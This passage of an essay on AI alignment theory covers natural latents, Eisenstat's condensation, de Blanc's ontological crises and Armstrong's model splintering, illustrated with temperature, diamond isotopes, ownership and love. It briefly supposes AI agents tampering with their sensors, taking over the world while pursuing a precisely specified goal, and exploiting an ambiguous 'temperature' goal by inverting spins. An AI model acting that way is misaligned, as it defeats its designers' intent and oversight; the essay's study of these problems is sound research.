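Here $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $X$. Mediation requires $\Lambda$ to contain everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy prevents it from containing anything else.

An earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, gives a simple, exact example. Alice draws random green and purple lines. Bob copies only her green lines and adds random purple ones of his own. The pattern of green lines is a natural latent over the two pictures because anyone can identify it from either picture, and Alice's purple lines are unrelated to Bob's.

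For an approximate case, suppose that a coin is equally likely to have a 60% or a 40% chance of landing heads, and that two people flip it 1,000 times each. Given the bias, the first run provides no further information about the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy very nearly holds. A 60% coin gives about 600 heads, and the chance that it gives fewer than 500 is less than one in a billion, so either person can tell which bias the coin has. With runs of ten flips, each person would guess wrong about 27% of the time, and redundancy would fail. The exact number of heads in the first run isn't a natural latent either, since the person with the second run can't recover it.

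Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, well-separated chunks all have the same temperature, and given that temperature, their detailed states are almost independent. They also expect natural latents wherever there is a gap between time scales. In Korenblum and Shalloway's example, the slow variable that identified the particle's valley would be a natural latent over the particle's present and later positions.

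### When one agent's concept must translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models contain latent variables $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. It has two premises:

- Alice and Bob divide some portion of the world into the same parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and give the same probabilities for what they will observe there.
- Each agent's latent mediates between the two parts in that agent's own model.

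Under these premises, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The exact version can be proved as follows. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. By redundancy, we can calculate it from either part, so $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Given any value of Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent because his latent mediates between them, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of $\Lambda_B$ therefore determines the value of $\Lambda_A$.

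For the other direction, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. So if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might have, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Bob's latent may contain more than Alice's. He might track both the coin's bias and the year it was minted, while she tracks only the bias, which could still be computed from his latent. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept, though they still have to work out which of Bob's words corresponds to which of Alice's.

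### The cost of approximation

Real cases are approximate. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits for each part, then with two parts

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \leq \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, again with two runs of 1,000 flips. They ask how well the bias determines which side came up more often in the first run. The second run has the same majority about 98% of the time, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Mediation is exact, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias actually has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from coins close to fair.

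The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, treating each roll as a separate part gives a poor guarantee, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two runs of 500.

An average in bits can also hide rare disagreements that matter to a goal. Suppose Alice and Bob classify electricity grids as safe or unsafe, and disagree at random in one case in a thousand, which amounts to only about 0.011 bits. Yet in the previous section, bad states that made up one part in a thousand of a cell were enough to ruin the cell for an agent that compared ten plans.

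### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a useful natural latent exists. In the gas of three molecules, each molecule is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If we treat each molecule as a part, the parts are independent, so a variable that we could work out from each molecule alone must be a constant. "At least two on the left" is therefore not a natural latent over these parts, even though it is a clear goal.

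If the parts are instead two photographs of the box taken at the same instant, each shows where every molecule is, so the natural latent is the entire microstate. The gas is the same in both cases, but the natural latent has gone from nothing to the entire microstate because we chose different parts. Shalizi and Moore held that nature has no preferred questions, and the premise that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way involves a similar choice.

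The theorem also does not prove that agents will use natural latents when they exist. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that many will. An agent that can store or transmit little information benefits from using the smallest variable that mediates, while an agent whose inputs may be missing or faulty benefits from using a variable it can recover from several sources. This argument is plausible, but the theorem does not depend on it.

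### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is an account of shared concepts based on how information is organized. Demski explains it in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk where clerks keep notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

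Suppose visitors to a railway station ask about trains to York, trains to Leeds, or both. Answering a question about either destination takes 30 pages specific to that destination, plus the same 10 pages about holidays.

| Arrangement | York only | Leeds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 70 pages | 70 pages | 70 pages |
| One notebook per destination, holiday pages copied into each | 40 | 40 | 80 |
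| A separate notebook for the holiday pages | 40 | 40 | 70 |

The third arrangement is best or tied for best in every column, and it isolates "holidays" as a concept. Ordinary data compression minimizes only the total length, so the first arrangement would suffice for it.

In the probabilistic version, latent variables replace notebooks and bits replace pages. For any set of questions $S$ with answers $X_S$,

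$$\sum_{\Lambda \text{ needed for } S} H(\Lambda \mid \text{latents above } \Lambda) \;\geq\; H(X_S),$$

where the latents above $\Lambda$ are those that help with all the same questions and more. A condensation is *perfect* if the two sides are equal for every $S$. Eisenstat proves that two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables must approximately correspond.

The two theories agree on simple cases, such as repeated flips of one coin, where both find the coin's bias. But a natural latent is a single variable common to all the parts, while a condensation also has variables for information that only some questions share and for noise that affects only one, so it can describe a hierarchy, such as a tree and its branches. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that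 the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this reservation, since it also gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents.

According to Demski, a perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat writes that he would like less artificial examples than his current one, in which each observation combines rolls of several dice with unknown biases. He also discusses a random walk whose timeline we can divide into intervals, and those into smaller ones, at different points. Each division gives a valid set of latents, but he expects a variable in one set to correspond to a few variables in another rather than exactly one. We don't yet know what his theorem can establish about two different renormalization schemes for the same magnet.

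Demski explains in *Condensation and Relevance* that both theories assume the agents already share a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive further shared concepts from those. In condensation, the given variables are the questions an agent needs to answer, so two agents with different questions may organize the same world differently.

### Inputs to values and the values themselves

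If the things people care about are natural latents, the pointers problem becomes much easier, because a person's concept of a tree will correspond to some variable in the machine's model. Wentworth claims that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about the stronger claim that the values themselves are.

A goal that fits a coarse-graining has the form $U(x) = V(f(x))$, as described in the opening section. Shared concepts would determine $f$ but not $V$. Two cooks can have the same concept of salt and disagree about how much to put in the soup. Even ten shared yes-or-no concepts give 1,024 combinations, and there are $2^{1024}$ ways to sort those into acceptable and unacceptable.

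Wentworth accepts this limit. In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he imagines an AI optimizing for a precise specification of "a strawberry on a plate". It would produce a real strawberry on a real plate, but might take over the world or knock over vases in the process. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes a more ambitious plan that needs $V$ as well as $f$. Researchers would find the part of an AI that works like a utility function and replace it with the user's values, written in the AI's own concepts.

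A commenter in the same discussion finds the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Unique objects are another difficulty. Wentworth notes that if the Earth were destroyed and one tree survived, much of its genetic sequence would no longer predict anything far away, so it would stop being a natural abstraction. The same is true of the grandmother's letters if nobody else has a copy. Photocopying them would make her words a natural latent over the original and the copy, although the family valued the words just as much before.

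### Do goals create concepts or only select them?

Critics of the hypothesis object that people who want different things form different abstractions. One commenter gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by picturing how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moves relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had equal trouble with Western maps, although both groups were crossing the same sea. Another commenter points out that the best *lossy* compression of a system depends on the agent's goals, unlike the best *lossless* compression. An agent with little memory has to discard some information, and what it can do without depends on what it wants.

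Wentworth replies that an agent's values affect which concepts it uses, but not which concepts are available. People on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow, and an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface may have no concept of trees. But he expects the possible concepts to be roughly discrete, so that there is no concept almost identical to that of a tree but slightly different. This would explain why people can learn a word from a few examples. If every slightly different boundary were a possible meaning, they would need an enormous number of examples to identify the right one.

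A critic doubts that the available concepts form a discrete set. If a computer picks the best 100 colours for storing a picture of a dog, the palette changes a little when the dog or the camera angle does, so concepts might also shift gradually with an agent's values. Wentworth answers by comparing the problem to finding clusters in data. Different algorithms place the centre of a cluster slightly differently, but they find six clusters, or three, or two, with no continuous range of options in between. His answer works if people only need to identify which concept someone means. It is less reassuring when a powerful agent optimizes for the concept, because small differences at the boundary are then the ones that matter.

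Few dispute that an agent's goals influence which variables it models. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt in which an agent's choices reveal an approximate causal model of its environment if the agent performs almost optimally under many changes to that environment. The theorem covers only the variables that affect the agent's utility, so an agent whose goals differ from ours could lack a concept that people need.

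Whether goals also create concepts depends on the case. Wentworth's reply is convincing for temperature and fairly convincing for trees, but less so for weeds, because a weed is a plant that grows where a gardener doesn't want it. Botanically identical dandelions can be weeds in one garden and a salad crop in the next. An observer could learn what counts as a weed by studying the gardener, but only by learning what the gardener wants, so the concept can't help to define that goal independently.

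Ownership raises a similar difficulty. American law once gave landowners all the space above their land, until aircraft made that impractical and the law changed. Wentworth regards such cases as people correcting a poor definition of a concept they already had. But it is hard to see what could have determined how high a farmer's property extended before aircraft existed. Wentworth does agree that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. Human goals have made property boundaries a natural macrovariable in this way, because the boundaries now affect where people build and fly, and anyone who wants to predict that has to know where the boundaries are.

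### Evidence so far

An early test in 2021 supported the first part of the hypothesis in a simple setting, a large random network of variables with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. The test compared two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts, captured what the regions had in common. People have no concepts for parts of a random network, so the test couldn't show whether such summaries match human concepts.

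Wentworth and Lorell cite other researchers' evidence that different agents converge on the same concepts. People learn each other's words quickly, researchers find recognizable human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can often merge parts of separately trained networks. This is evidence of shared concepts, but many of those networks learned from text and captioned pictures that people made. A network trained to predict English captions would tend to learn English categories, whether or not an agent without such data would form them.

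Much of the related work from 2025 and 2026 is also theoretical. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* shows that a learner can identify hidden concepts if it sees diverse enough classes of data. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's internal representations are linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of the underlying concepts. One of these conditions, that the text nearly determines the concepts, resembles redundancy.

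*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) looked for known concepts in the features that standard methods extract from existing networks. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. The experiment didn't test for mediation or redundancy, so it isn't direct evidence against natural latents. But it makes the plan to rewrite an AI's goal in its own concepts look harder, since the model may have the right concept without keeping it anywhere that engineers can adjust separately.

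Wentworth proposes testing the whole hypothesis with an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. Researchers could apply it to the real world and check whether it returned concepts that people recognize. The field still seems some way from building one. Shallow Review estimates that one to ten people work on natural abstractions full time, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes the existing literature for having too few worked examples and connecting them only loosely to the mathematics.

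## Keeping a goal when the theory of the world changes

Even if people and a machine start with the same concepts, the machine may later learn a better theory that doesn't use some of them. A goal stated in the old terms then has to be restated or dropped. Natural latents guarantee a translation only between models that predict the same observations, but people usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something different. Physicists have kept many of their quantities through repeated changes of theory, and temperature is a good example of how they do it.

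### Three definitions of temperature

Temperature began as the reading on a thermometer. In the nineteenth century, Rudolf Clausius connected it to the motion of molecules in a gas:

$$m\langle v^2\rangle = kT,$$

where $m$ is a molecule's mass, $v$ is its velocity along any one direction, and the brackets mean an average. Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, complain that even good books on the philosophy of science treat this as the general link between mechanics and thermodynamics. It holds only for a special class of systems, though an important one.

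The more general definition uses entropy. Suppose two bodies can exchange energy with each other but with nothing else. They settle where their total entropy is greatest, which is where moving a little more energy across would no longer raise it. At that point $dS/dE$ is the same for both bodies. A thermometer also exchanges energy with a body until the two are in balance, so physicists define temperature by

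$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{dS}{dE}.$$

For a gas of $n$ single atoms, $S$ is $\tfrac{3}{2}nk\ln E$ plus terms that don't involve $E$. The definition then gives $E/n = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$, which is Clausius's result.

The new definition also covers systems that the kinetic one doesn't. In 1951, Edward Purcell and Robert Pound experimented on the nuclear spins in a crystal of lithium fluoride. These spins reach equilibrium among themselves in about a hundred-thousandth of a second but take minutes to exchange energy with the rest of the crystal, so for a while they have a temperature of their own. Purcell and Pound reversed the magnetic field too fast for the spins to follow, which left most of them in the high-energy direction instead of the low-energy one.

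If each of $n$ spins has two energy levels separated by $\epsilon$, and $n_1$ of them are in the upper level, then

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{k}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{n-n_1}{n_1}.$$

Frenkel and Warren (2014) explain in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures* that, for spins in a magnetic field, the temperature defined by entropy becomes negative once more than half the spins are excited. Adding energy then leaves fewer possible arrangements, so entropy falls as energy rises. The kinetic definition gives no value here, because a spin's energy in the field isn't energy of motion.

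Negative temperatures are hotter than positive ones. Heat flows from the body with lower $1/T$ to the one with higher $1/T$, so inverted spins would warm any ordinary object they touched. Ordinary matter can't have a negative temperature, so the two would end up at a positive temperature, and no ordinary thermometer would read below zero kelvin.

Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, think the mistake is in the definition of entropy. Boltzmann's entropy counts the states at energy $E$. They prefer a definition usually credited to Gibbs, which counts all states at energy $E$ or below. That count never falls as energy rises, so the temperature can't be negative. The two definitions give nearly the same temperature for most large systems, but enormously different temperatures for inverted spins.

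### An agent told to keep something warm

Suppose an agent must keep a sample at 300 K or warmer, and its designers were thinking only of ordinary matter. The sample turns out to be a set of 100 spins, which are at 300 K when 25 are excited. Someone reverses the field, and now 75 are excited. Has the agent met its goal?

| Meaning of "temperature" | 25 excited | 75 excited | Is the second at least 300 K? |
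|---|---|---|---|
| Mean kinetic energy | no value | no value | no answer |
| $1/T = dS/dE$, Boltzmann's entropy | 300 K | −300 K | no |
| $1/T = dS/dE$, Gibbs's entropy | about 300 K | over a billion K | yes |
| Heat flow to or from a body at 300 K | none | the spins warm the body | yes |

All four rules give the same answer for a large flask of warm argon, so the designers had no reason to choose between them. The choice would matter even more to an agent told to make the sample as hot as possible. It would avoid inverting the spins under the second rule but try to invert them under the last two.

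### De Blanc's method

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave this problem its name. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its ontology, the set of things and states in terms of which it models the world, and its goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. His first example is also about temperature. An agent has to hold a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as a movement of atoms, and then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

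An agent may stop working when its model of the world changes. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects loose change until a prankster "upgrades" its model of the world to particle physics. Its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes when given particles. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, lets an agent search its learned model for structures that match the designer's specifications, but notes that the agent may find none.

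One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent might tamper with its sensors. He prefers to translate the goal into the terms of the new theory.

His method applies to models with a finite number of states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and another matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe. The aim is to find a map $\phi$ from each *new* state to a probability distribution over the *old* states. A new state is then worth the average of the old utilities:

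$$U_1(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\,U_0(r).$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a map $\psi$ in the other direction and asks how well each model can simulate the other. We take a new state, translate it into the old model with $\phi$, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back with $\psi$. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also agree about observations. The best pair of maps minimizes

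$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program found the following map. The last row adds a different goal for comparison.

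| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would expect this result for the original goal. The second goal gives the middle cell half the value of success, but nothing about the corridor justifies that value. It comes from a poor match between the old and new models. Stepping left from the new middle cell always leads to new cell 2, but translating into the old model and back gives that outcome a probability of only about 35%.

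The map isn't unique either. The program started from random guesses and found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best result of ten runs. More computing might find the best-scoring map, but two maps can also tie. This can happen with the owner who wants the original wedding ring and not an exact duplicate. Suppose the old and new models each have two states that look the same, one for each ring, and one action that swaps the rings. Matching the original with the original gives a perfect score, and so does matching the original with the duplicate. The two maps turn the same goal into opposite ones. The owner could remember which ring is which, but de Blanc's criterion uses only the transition and observation probabilities.

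Even a unique best map can miss what the designer wanted. In the old corridor, "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" pick out the same cell. In the new corridor, the first picks out cell 5 and the second cell 4. The old utility function, $(0,0,0,1)$, doesn't show which one the designer meant. The map sends the old right end to cell 5 because the two cells look and behave alike, so the match is based on prediction rather than on the designer's intent.

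de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Later work sometimes assumes that a translation is available. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), for instance, considers an AI model so capable that a linear map turns its features into a person's. A value that depends only on the person's features then carries over directly, but it can't distinguish between two situations that those features describe identically.

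### Diamonds and isotopes

A standard example in AI safety is an agent told to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks precise, since diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others. Suppose the designers and the agent know about atoms but not nuclei, and the agent then discovers that carbon comes in isotopes. Nearly all carbon is carbon-12, about 1% is the heavier carbon-13, and a trace is carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen.

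While every carbon atom seemed to have the same mass, it made no difference whether "more diamond" meant more atoms or more kilograms. Now the two can conflict. A 1.05-kilogram heap of pure carbon-13 diamond is heavier than a kilogram of pure carbon-12 diamond but has about 3% fewer atoms. The agent also has to decide whether carbon-14, which decays into nitrogen, counts in full.

The agent could do something much stranger if its utility function recognizes only indivisible carbon atoms and returns zero for any world without them. Let $p$ be the probability it still gives to the old theory. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

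$$p\,U_{\text{old}}(a) + (1-p)\times 0.$$

Since $p$ multiplies the value of every action equally, it doesn't affect which action is best. Even if $p$ is one in a billion, the agent acts as if the old theory were true. It might plan for a world in which a huge computer built from indivisible atoms is faking the evidence for nuclei, and ignore the diamonds its designers wanted.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, calls the general problem *model splintering*. In the slides *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong describes ontological crises as the cases in which models of physics splinter, and places moral concepts beside them. His *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020) makes the idea precise. A better model comes with a map $q$ from some of its situations to those of the old model. If $R$ is the old reward function, the new one, $R^*$, must satisfy

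$$R^*(e) = R(q(e)) \quad \text{wherever } q(e) \text{ is defined.}$$

If exactly one natural $R^*$ does this, the goal survives the change. Otherwise, the new model *splinters* the goal. Whether an $R^*$ is natural is a matter of judgement.

This equation has the same form as $U(x) = V(f(x))$ in the opening section. In that section we started with the utility of the detailed states, and a coarse version might not exist. Now we are starting with the coarse values, so we can always copy them onto the detailed states that $q$ covers. The difficulty is with the situations that $q$ doesn't cover.

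### Why better predictions don't settle the matter

Physicists can test rival definitions of temperature. Anatole Abragam and Warren Proctor brought two equal sets of spins into contact, one with zero energy, halfway between the lowest and highest possible, and the other with the highest. The two sets ended up with equal energy. Baldovin and colleagues say that Boltzmann's entropy predicts this result and Gibbs's doesn't. They still call the choice between the temperatures defined from these entropies "a matter of taste", because physicists can describe the same facts using the number of states at each energy instead of either temperature. Physicists can drop a quantity that stops being useful, as they did with caloric, the fluid that many of them once took heat to be.

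An agent whose goal was to fill a house with caloric can't drop the concept so easily. It could look for the most similar real fluid, give up the goal, or ask why anyone wanted caloric. If the purpose was to keep a baby comfortable, asking why is clearly the most sensible option. A better theory can then help choose a replacement for caloric, because it predicts which quantity affects the baby's comfort and shows that inverted nuclear spins have almost no effect on it.

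This works because warmth was a means to something else. It also moves the problem to "comfort", which may need translating too. If the agent wants diamond for its own sake, it has no further purpose to consult. Two such agents could agree on every prediction about carbon-13, yet only one of them might want it, and neither would be making a scientific mistake. Demski's suggestion of valuing propositions about everyday things directly would keep nuclei out of the goal's definition, but the agent would still have to decide whether an old word covers a new case.

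### Keeping the old verdicts

The conservative answer is to follow Armstrong's equation and keep the old judgments wherever both theories apply. Someone who prefers a warm kitchen to a cold one then has no reason to stop after learning that heat is molecular motion. This is a good default, and people already do something like it. Wei Dai observes that they keep their everyday picture of the world, with its people and objects, and use physics only to improve some of their predictions. They have never had to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Wei Dai doubts that this approach would still work if people had vast numbers of copies or merged into group minds.

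The rule doesn't determine which definition to use in new situations. Every definition in the temperature table agrees with the old verdicts on warm argon, so they all satisfy it. A capable agent is likely to reach new situations, because a new theory often makes new actions possible. Nobody could have inverted a crystal's spins by accident while trying to heat it, but an agent that knows the physics and is looking for the highest "temperature" might do it on purpose.

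The rule can also preserve mistakes in familiar situations. If the charity that discovered scurvy had assigned the old value of "fed" to both the healthy and the sick children, the discovery would have made no difference to its goal. The charity was right to change its earlier judgment, but it couldn't have derived that change from nutritional theory alone.

A more cautious agent could act only in ways that satisfy every plausible extension of its goal. It could keep the sample warm without inverting the spins, or prefer one heap of diamond to another only if the first had both more atoms and more mass. It would give up some opportunities, and someone would have to list the extensions. Sometimes no action satisfies them all. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that doesn't know whether its designer meant "the right end" or "three steps from the left end" can't stand in both cells, so it has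 to ask the designer or guess.

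## Where the analogy with human values fails

Physicists who disagree about temperature can put two sets of spins in contact and see what happens. The agent in the corridor can ask its designer which cell was meant, but no experiment on the corridor would show either of them the answer. Values differ from macrovariables in other ways too. People care about tiny details, past events and particular individuals. They care about things at several scales at once, and often describe them in words that nobody has managed to define physically. Some of these differences rule out choosing a goal's level of description the way physicists choose theirs, while others only make it harder.

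### No experiment confirms a value

Physicists trust temperature because laws stated in terms of it work. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that moral facts have no such support. *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarizes his dispute with Nicholas Sturgeon. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation is that a proton went through it. When someone sees hoodlums burning a cat and thinks "that's wrong", Harman holds that the best explanation is that this person already believes cruelty to animals is wrong, and that we don't also need to assume the act *is* wrong.

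Sturgeon answered that moral facts do explain things. One of his examples is Midshipman Woodworth, whose job was to lead the rescue of settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon explains Woodworth's conduct by saying that he was "no damned good". A defender of Harman can reply that Woodworth was vain, indecisive, unreliable and indifferent to the people he was meant to save, and that these traits explain his conduct without any moral verdict. Sturgeon thinks having these traits is what made Woodworth no good, much as being H₂O is what makes something water.

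The objection to Sturgeon would also count against temperature, which explains nothing more once we know the position and momentum of every molecule in a gas. Physicists keep temperature because it predicts nearly as well from far less information. It is therefore fairer to test "no damned good" as Robertson tests macrostates, by checking whether the details would change the prediction. Here they would, because officers who are no damned good can act differently. A vain and indecisive one never reaches the settlers, while a ruthless and efficient one reaches them and robs them.

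Another of Sturgeon's examples is stronger. He argues that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helps explain why widespread opposition arose when and where it did. The severity of a system of slavery might well predict opposition to it, whatever form the severity took. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, a common view is that we can investigate facts empirically if they can help causally explain our experiences. On that view, we could investigate severity empirically.

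Even if Sturgeon is right, a slave trader in 1790 could accept his explanation, use it to forecast where abolitionists would appear, and go on trading. The explanation's success supports sorting systems of slavery by severity but gives the trader no reason to prefer the milder ones. Shared concepts are limited in the same way, since they can supply the inputs to a person's values but not the values themselves.

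People change their values after trying things out. Someone who longs for solitude might take a job in a remote lighthouse and find it miserable. The experience tests their prediction about how solitude would feel. A hermit might feel the same loneliness but value it as a discipline, and neither need be wrong about any fact.

Physics also rests on a choice that no experiment confirms. Shalizi and Moore said that nature has no preferred questions, so physicists have to choose what to predict before they can test their variables. This is the best reply to the claim that the analogy fails, but it likens choosing a goal to choosing a question, and the physicists' procedure doesn't determine which question to choose.

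### Small differences without large effects

Differences that are negligible in mass or energy can matter a great deal to people. A signature on a will uses less than a milligram of ink and can decide who gets a house. A change to one particular letter, out of some three billion in the genome, causes sickle-cell disease in anyone who inherits it from both parents.

A physicist can answer that these small differences matter because they have large effects later. One family moves into the house and another doesn't, and the altered gene deforms red blood cells throughout the body. Similarly, as a magnet cools through its critical temperature, a very weak field can determine which way the whole magnet points. The orders FIRE and HALT also differed by only a few spins and led to very different outcomes.

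We can test this reply with a small difference that people care about and that never grows. Suppose a man dies alone in a hospice, and his last ten minutes are either painful or peaceful, depending on the activity of some of his nerve cells. Nobody learns which, and his body is cremated the next week. Almost everyone would prefer him to have died peacefully.

Strictly speaking, the difference never disappears, because the microscopic laws don't erase information. The molecules of smoke will always be in slightly different places. But no macrovariable that anyone would think to track depends on the difference, and no later event makes one death better than the other. Applying the renormalization group would discard the difference, and so would a forecaster predicting the following year.

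A goal defined over macrovariables can still include the man's pain, because "in pain" is itself a coarse description. It covers an enormous number of microstates of his brain and helps predict what he does while the pain lasts. The case does show that the size and duration of a variable's effects are poor measures of its importance. A goal may need very fine distinctions between states of one person's brain and none between storms on Jupiter, even though the storms have larger and longer-lasting effects.

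### A gift and a theft

Ann owns a bicycle, and a week later Ben has it. Whether this is all right depends on how he got it. Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, calls a principle *historical* if it makes the justice of a distribution depend on how it came about, and *current time-slice* if it makes justice depend only on who has what now. According to Nozick, people are entitled to what they acquired justly from nature or received justly from someone else who was entitled to it, and a further principle covers the correction of past injustices.

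Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in a proof, but he points out that the steps in a proof don't have to be carried out, while the transfers do. A conclusion is true if someone could have deduced it from true premises, but a thief isn't entitled to keep what he took just because his victims could have given it to him.

People who reject Nozick's politics can accept this point. One of his own examples is a socialist who believes that workers are entitled to what they produce. This socialist would object to a distribution that had the same shape as the ideal one but swapped the workers' and owners' shares.

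Nozick says that a time-slice principle does no better with a sequence of distributions than with a single one. Whether Ben received the bicycle from Ann as a gift or stole it, the sequence is "Ann has it, then Ben has it". We can supply the missing information about the transfer by tracking who is entitled to the bicycle as a second variable. A gift then changes both the holder and the person entitled, while a theft changes only the holder.

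| What happened | Who has the bicycle | Who is entitled to it | Just? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gave it to Ben | Ben | Ben | yes |
| Ben stole it | Ben | Ann | no |
| Ben stole it, and Ann took it back | Ann | Ann | yes, apart from any compensation |

The two variables and the next event determine the next row, so nobody has to keep the whole history. Physicists do the same for hysteresis when they replace the record of past magnetic fields with the iron's present magnetization.

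The analogy fails when we consider why someone would add the variable. Physicists add magnetization because it improves their predictions, and they can measure it in the iron, whereas no measurement of a bicycle shows who is entitled to it. *Exploring the Influence of Object Similarity and Desirability on Children’s Ownership Identification* (Hartley and Bird, 2022) describes ownership as something people construct in thought rather than a visible quality of an object, though even preschool children are sensitive to an object's ownership history.

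Knowing who is entitled to what often does help with prediction, since thefts lead to police reports and better locks. But suppose Ann had forgotten she owned the bicycle, nobody else knew about it, and Ben later forgets taking it. The gift and the theft then have the same future in every respect that anyone would want to predict. Shalizi and Moore's method would put them in the same causal state, but by Nozick's principles the gift is still just and the theft unjust.

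A goal can accommodate this if its utility function takes whole histories as input instead of momentary states. In some cases that makes the goal shorter. Nozick imagines a society that starts with any distribution of wealth the reader prefers. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. After many such payments, gifts, bets and inheritances, no simple pattern describes who has what, although the distribution arose through transfers that followed a few rules. Someone who cares about those rules can state the goal in a page, which is far shorter than a list of the acceptable distributions.

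### This person and not a copy

Nozick thought that love is historical in the same way. People may fall in love with someone because of certain characteristics, but they don't transfer their love to the next person who has them, or has more of them. *Love and History* (Grau 2010) defends this view with an analogy from Robert Kraut. The word "stapler" applies to anything that fits a description, while a proper name belongs to one individual because of a chain of past events and doesn't pass to a perfect lookalike. On this view love works like a name, but macrovariables work like "stapler", since two molecules of the same kind can trade places without changing the pressure.

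Suppose someone replaces a woman's husband with a perfect copy, memories included, while she sleeps, and the original lives contentedly elsewhere with a copy of her. Neither the woman nor her original husband ever finds out, and every prediction about the marriage stays the same. Grau cites another philosopher, Mark Bernstein, who writes that he would regard such a swap of his own wife as a "tremendous loss", even though he couldn't perceive any difference.

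Derek Parfit took the opposite view. He imagined falling in love with a woman called Mary Smith, who then copies herself with a machine, and argued that he ought to love the copy too. He agreed that love wouldn't transfer to her identical twin, since the twin doesn't remember the relationship. But the copy does seem to remember it, and in his view nothing else about the past could matter. On this account, history matters to love only through what it contributes to the present and future, which is also how physicists treat history.

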